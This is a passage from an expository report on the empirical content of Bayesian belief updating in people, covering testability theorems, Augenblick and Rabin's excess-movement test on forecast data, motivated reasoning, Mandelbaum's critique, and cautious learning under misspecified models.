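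|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not how often each colour turns up | The later beliefs average 50% | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| How often each colour turns up | 50% lies between the later beliefs | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Which signals can turn up at all | Only beliefs of 0% and 100% must stay put | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The middle row is an example of a theorem in Shmaya and Yariv's *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (2016). A person who starts at 50% and moves to 90% after a red chip, or to 45% otherwise, must think that red has a probability r for which 0.9r + 0.45(1 − r) = 0.5, so r is 1/9. That means a red chip must, in their view, turn up 20% of the time if the claim is true and about 2% of the time if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives exactly 90% and 45%. With more than two possible states, the prior must be a weighted average of the posteriors, with a positive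 weight on each.

Anyone who watched a few dozen draws would notice that red is not rare. Shmaya and Yariv similarly conclude that if nothing limits how participants understand an experiment, "anything goes", and apparent overconfidence or stubbornness is consistent with Bayes' rule. The rule becomes testable when the design limits what participants can suppose, for instance by generating the information during the experiment.

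The last row follows Molavi's *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (2021), which also lets people expect signals that never arrive. Someone who ends at 60% or 55% has an average later belief of 57.5%. They are a Bayesian if they also gave a 13% chance to a third signal that would have refuted the claim, because 0.87 × 57.5% + 0.13 × 0% = 50%, their starting belief. If the third signal never comes, an experimenter who records only beliefs cannot know that the person thought it was possible. Similarly, death penalty supporters who became more convinced after an unfavourable study may have been expecting a more damaging one.

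Molavi proves that if there are finitely many possible states and the prior gives each of them some probability, Bayes' rule places no restriction on the posteriors. The only remaining restriction is that a probability of zero can never rise. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, found that people break this rule. Participants who had put a statement's probability at 0% or 100% still revised it when they met contrary evidence. But a person who says 100% may mean 99.6%, in which case revising it is consistent with Bayes' rule.

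When the unknown is a number without limits, the tails provide another test. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by the prior gives

p(θ | x) / p(θ) = p(x | θ) / p(x)

If the likelihood has a maximum, the right-hand side does too, so the posterior cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the prior at any value. The posterior may be wider than the prior, as it was after the report of 4 from a source that sometimes knows nothing, but its tails cannot be heavier. Molavi (2025) shows in *Misspecified Bayesianism* that this restriction holds even when the person's model is wrong. A person who starts with a normal prior and ends, on average, with a Laplace-shaped belief is therefore not a Bayesian under any assumptions. I doubt anyone could run this test on people, though, because it would require asking them for the probabilities of values so extreme that they have never had to think about them.

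### Asking people what they expect to believe

A more practical remedy is to measure people's beliefs before and after, and also ask them to predict where their beliefs will end up. Bohren and Hauser (2024) add this *belief forecast* in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*. They prove that exactly one model of the signals, right or wrong, fits both the forecast and the later beliefs if two conditions hold. The forecast must average out to the current belief, and the beliefs the person considers possible must be the same ones they can actually reach.

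Suppose a person answers 80% after a red chip and 20% after a blue one, when the chips are only 70% accurate. If they predicted those answers before the draw, they are a Bayesian who overrates the chips. If they predicted 70% or 30%, no model of the chips fits both the prediction and the answers. Similarly, the person who starts at 50% and ends at 90% or 45% must predict a one-in-nine chance of ending at 90%. If they predict an even chance, they expect to end at 67.5% on average, but a Bayesian's average expected belief must equal their current belief.

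The forecast distinguishes a wrong assumption from a wrong rule, which no single change of opinion can do. It works less well when many signals are possible because, as Bohren and Hauser note, the condition on surprising beliefs then excludes very little.

### Movement without learning

Outside a laboratory, we often have only a record of someone's changing probability for an event and don't know what they read or heard in between. Augenblick and Rabin devised a test for such records, based on the idea that a Bayesian who keeps changing their mind should, on average, become more certain of the answer.

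Let π be the person's current probability and π′ their next one. The movement is the squared change, (π′ − π)², and the uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For one step, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

The person already knows π, and a Bayesian's next belief equals π on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Adding up the steps shows that expected total movement equals the expected total fall in uncertainty. If the person eventually learns the answer, uncertainty falls to zero, so expected total movement is π(1 − π), where π is the starting belief.

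The two coins from the start of the report illustrate this. The belief that both will land heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to zero and stays there, for a total of 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 1/4 × 3/4.

A single record can be suspicious if its total movement is large enough. From a starting belief of 50%, total movement should average 1/4. Because movement is never negative, the total can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to about 2.07. A person who starts at 50%, drops to 25% and then swings nine times between 25% and 75% reaches 2.31. A Bayesian with correct assumptions would have less than a 5% chance of moving that much, even though no single swing is remarkable.

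The test misses some errors. At a belief of 50%, the factor (2π − 1) is zero, so any reaction passes, including any answer after seeing a single chip from one of two equally likely bags. The test also seldom detects a wrong starting point. In simulations with 100 belief records each, it flagged people who started at 60% instead of the correct 50% about 6% of the time, barely more often than it flags faultless Bayesians.

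Failing the test also doesn't prove that someone used the wrong rule, because the test's averages hold only if the person's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose a person correctly believes something is 80% likely and sees a signal that is 60% accurate, but thinks the signal is 80% accurate. Under Bayes' rule, their belief rises to 94% if the signal supports it and falls to 50% if it doesn't. Given how often each signal really arrives, their belief falls to 74.7% on average, so they show too much movement. As with forecasters' errors, the failure shows only that either the rule or the assumptions were wrong.

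Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large collections of probabilities.

| Source of the probabilities | Number of probabilities | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting 291 world events | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a website that estimates each baseball team's chance of winning during a game | 926,083 | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting exchange, during sports matches | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

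The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have under Bayesian updating. Careless reporting is an unlikely cause, since random slips would have to be about 13 percentage points around a belief of 50% to produce the excess. Excess movement also seems to be a lasting trait. Among people who reported more often than average, excess movement in the first and second halves of the year had a correlation of 0.71. However, the organisers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so some may have updated with little thought.

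FanGraphs estimates a team's chances from how often teams won from similar positions in the past. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that it may use a detail of the game at one moment and ignore it at the next, which no Bayesian would do. Yet its probabilities are well calibrated: teams it gives an 80% chance win about 80% of the time. Good calibration therefore does not guarantee Bayesian updating from one moment to the next. The betting market's ratio comes closest to the Bayesian figure, and it falls to 1.01 without the smallest trades.

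Most opinions in this report are numerical estimates rather than probabilities, and testing them requires more data. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of best estimates, however erratic, is very likely under some process. An estimate that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 seems to move too much if the answer must be 0 or 1, but not if it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. Under Bayesian updating, the average squared shift must equal the average fall in variance. In the normal example with both variances equal to 1, each average is one half. To check this, an experimenter must ask people how unsure they are as well as what their best estimates are.

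### Predicting a new condition

An explanation made up to fit one result can still fail on another. Noor and Yang want theorists to give a plausible reason why people would hold the assumptions a theory attributes to them, and to work out what else those assumptions imply. The natural test is to estimate the assumptions in one condition and use them, unchanged, to predict behaviour in another.

The linear rule allows a simple version. Its fraction w satisfies

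w / (1 − w) = σ₀² / σₙ²

Suppose we measure how far someone's beliefs on two topics move after they hear from two sources. The prior variance is a property of the topic, and the noise variance is a property of the source.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Topic B | 4/5 | ? |

The three known fractions give ratios of 1, 1/4 and 4. In terms of variance, the person is four times as uncertain about topic B as about topic A, and treats source 2 as four times as noisy as source 1. The missing ratio is therefore 1, and the person should move halfway. We can choose variances to fit any three of the fractions, but those variances then determine the fourth. This prediction assumes that each source is equally accurate on both topics, which would be a poor assumption if, for example, a source were an economist and one of the topics were football.

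The same approach can distinguish distrust of the experimenter from ordinary underreaction. Suppose a letter has a 32% chance of being drawn from one of Beach's two decks and a 16% chance from the other. After seeing that letter, a person gives the first deck a probability of 60%, when the correct answer is 67%. They might believe there is only a 51% chance that the stated odds are true, and otherwise think that all six letters are equally likely in both decks. Or they might follow Grether's formula with an exponent of 0.58. If the letter's chances were instead 6% and 3%, a person with those doubts should answer 54%, while Grether's formula would still give 60% because it uses only the ratio of the two chances.

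Some of the Bayesian explanations in earlier sections have passed tests of this kind. A mistaken belief about pharaohs, measured in one group of students, predicted another group's answers, and players' responses to surprises in the cannon game reversed when the correct assumptions were reversed. Chen and Zaman's account of the Twitter experiment has not yet been tested this way, because they chose the biases to fit the one result they wanted to explain.

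### Wishful thinking or distrust

People who reject unwelcome news may distrust its source, or they may not want it to be true. We often cannot tell which from how their beliefs change. Suppose someone doubles the odds of any claim they want to be true whenever they state an opinion. If their private odds start at 1, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 3, and their stated odds rise from 2 to 6. A Bayesian who started with odds of 2 would state the same odds.

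Asking people how much they trust the source does not show whether their update is Bayesian either. A Bayesian should trust a source more after it reports something that agrees with their own opinion, as A did in the example of the possibly dishonest source. To detect wishful thinking, an experimenter needs welcome and unwelcome news that the person considers equally likely to be true.

One design achieves this by asking people for a number that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. A source that either always tells the truth or always lies then says that the truth is higher. By their own estimate, a truthful source would say this half the time, and so would a lying one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and their trust in the source should not change, whatever their prior and however suspicious they were at first. If people trust the source more when its message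 suits their politics, their initial distrust does not explain why.

Michael Thaler used this idea in a 2024 experiment on topics such as crime, climate change, gun control and racial discrimination. Agranov and Detkova report that people distorted new information in favour of their existing views, as motivated reasoning predicts. The conclusion depends on the starting number being accurate. If a person privately thinks there is a 60% chance that the truth is higher, hearing "higher" should raise their trust from 50% to 60%. Still, this leaves much less room for a Bayesian explanation than the freedom to pick any prior and any likelihood would.

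### Are Bayesian models just-so stories?

The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis complained in 2012 that many Bayesian models of the mind are "just-so stories", which fit the known facts only because their makers adjusted them to fit. The political scientist John Bullock thinks the same flexibility makes Bayes' rule a poor standard of rationality, because almost everyone can meet it, whether they reason well or badly.

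For example, *Troubles with Bayesianism* (Mandelbaum, 2018) notes that one of Jern and colleagues' models of the death penalty experiment works only if people think most others disagree with them. Nobody showed that the students thought this, and psychologists have repeatedly found the opposite, a *false consensus effect* in which people overestimate how many others share their views.

One can fairly reply that the charge applies to particular models and not to Bayes' rule in general. The rule alone predicts almost nothing, as Molavi's theorem confirms, but with a stated prior and likelihood it predicts exact numbers. The predictions about film takings, for example, had no adjustable parameters and could easily have been wrong. Bullock's objection is harder to answer. Bayes' rule is a standard of consistency, much like logic, and a valid argument can start from absurd premises. I think he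 is right that satisfying the rule is not enough to make someone rational, but it doesn't follow that breaking it is harmless.

Mandelbaum also makes the stronger claim that some belief change is not Bayesian at all. He distinguishes theorists who use Bayes' rule only to work out the best answer to a problem from those who think the mind approximates it, and he argues against the second view. In his account, unwelcome evidence causes discomfort, and people adjust their beliefs to relieve it. He calls this a *psychological immune system*, which reacts when evidence threatens a belief that is part of a person's identity.

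Mandelbaum's main evidence is Batson's experiment with the article denying that Jesus was divine. Believers who accepted the article became surer that Jesus was divine, while those who rejected it did not change their minds. According to Mandelbaum, no choice of priors can make this Bayesian. One of his reviewers suggested that people might reason that nobody would bother to fool them about God unless God existed. Mandelbaum answers that this explanation works only for people who think the article is a trick, and these believers thought it was true.

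That answer is good, but it doesn't quite establish the impossibility. Bayes' rule requires belief in a claim to fall only if the person thinks the evidence is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Batson asked people whether they believed the article, but not how likely such a discovery would be if Jesus were divine. Someone who said the discovery was less likely if Jesus were divine than if he were not, and then became surer of his divinity, would be violating Bayes' rule by their own account. Questions about these two likelihoods would be easy to add to almost any experiment on backfire.

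When people read arguments for and against a conspiracy to kill President Kennedy, only those with strong opinions moved further apart in their views. Jern and colleagues concede that their networks cannot explain this result, but the idea of a psychological immune system can. However, that idea also suggests that corrections should backfire most on beliefs people care about, and the large experiments found little sign of this.

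Mandelbaum's examples of stubbornness are less dramatic but harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating. In a series of studies by Craig Anderson and colleagues, some people only imagined why cautious or daring people might make better firefighters, yet they kept that view despite a large amount of invented data against it. Thinking up a reason may count as slight evidence, but not enough to outweigh the data. In another experiment, people learned from 20 patients' charts that one disease led to another, and they still believed this after 20 more charts showed that a third disease caused both. The researchers could not reproduce this result with any Bayesian model they tried.

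### When caution predicts better

So far, both sides have taken for granted that breaking Bayes' rule is a defect. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that it can be an advantage when every model a person is considering is wrong. Their cautious learner works out the Bayesian answer after each observation but moves only part of the way there:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior

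The fraction γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n after n observations, so the learner responds less and less to new ones but never stops updating.

Suppose a Bayesian is sure that a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, when it really lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. Heads are more common, so the odds grow without limit as the flips continue. The Bayesian approaches certainty in the wrong answer and keeps predicting an 80% chance of heads, however many flips they see.

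The cautious learner settles where the average Bayesian update is zero, which here is at a probability of 2/3 for the 80% coin. From there, a head would take a Bayesian to 8/9 and a tail to 1/3, and 0.6 × 8/9 + 0.4 × 1/3 is 2/3 again. The learner then predicts heads with probability 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%, which is the true chance. Bervoets and colleagues prove that, in general, the cautious learner's predictions approach those of the best possible mixture of the candidate models, whereas a Bayesian's predictions approach those of the best single candidate.

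The cautious learner predicts better but is still wrong about how the world works, giving a probability of 2/3 to a coin that isn't there. A Bayesian could predict as well by adding a 60% coin to the list of candidates. But people can't always list possibilities they haven't thought of, and on complicated subjects they may not be able to calculate with a longer list.

Statisticians have run into the same problem. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen found that more data led Bayes' rule to worse and worse models when the noise in simple regression problems was wrongly assumed to be constant. Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power, which they call the learning rate. Grether used the same device to describe people's errors.

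Cautious and Bayesian learners also differ less than they appear to. One step of the cautious rule gives the same belief as exact Bayesian updating by someone who thinks the observation had a probability of 1 − γ of being uninformative, as with a partly trusted source. Bervoets and colleagues point out that this substitute model has to change after every observation, so the cautious learner is Bayesian at each step but not across the whole sequence.

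This weakens the case for equating "Bayesian" with "rational", but mostly for people who update less than Bayes' rule requires. Bayes' rule makes the best use of a model that contains the truth, so someone who suspects that their model doesn't contain it has a reason to update less. If the suspicion is wrong, this caution does little harm in the long run, because Bervoets and colleagues note that the cautious learner still reaches the truth, only more slowly. Updating too much is more dangerous. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) shows that if someone's belief is more extreme than any the evidence could justify, a person who sets the terms of their dealings can exploit them without limit. In the experiments with bags of chips, even the defence of caution is weak, because the experimenter has told people every possibility and one of them is true.
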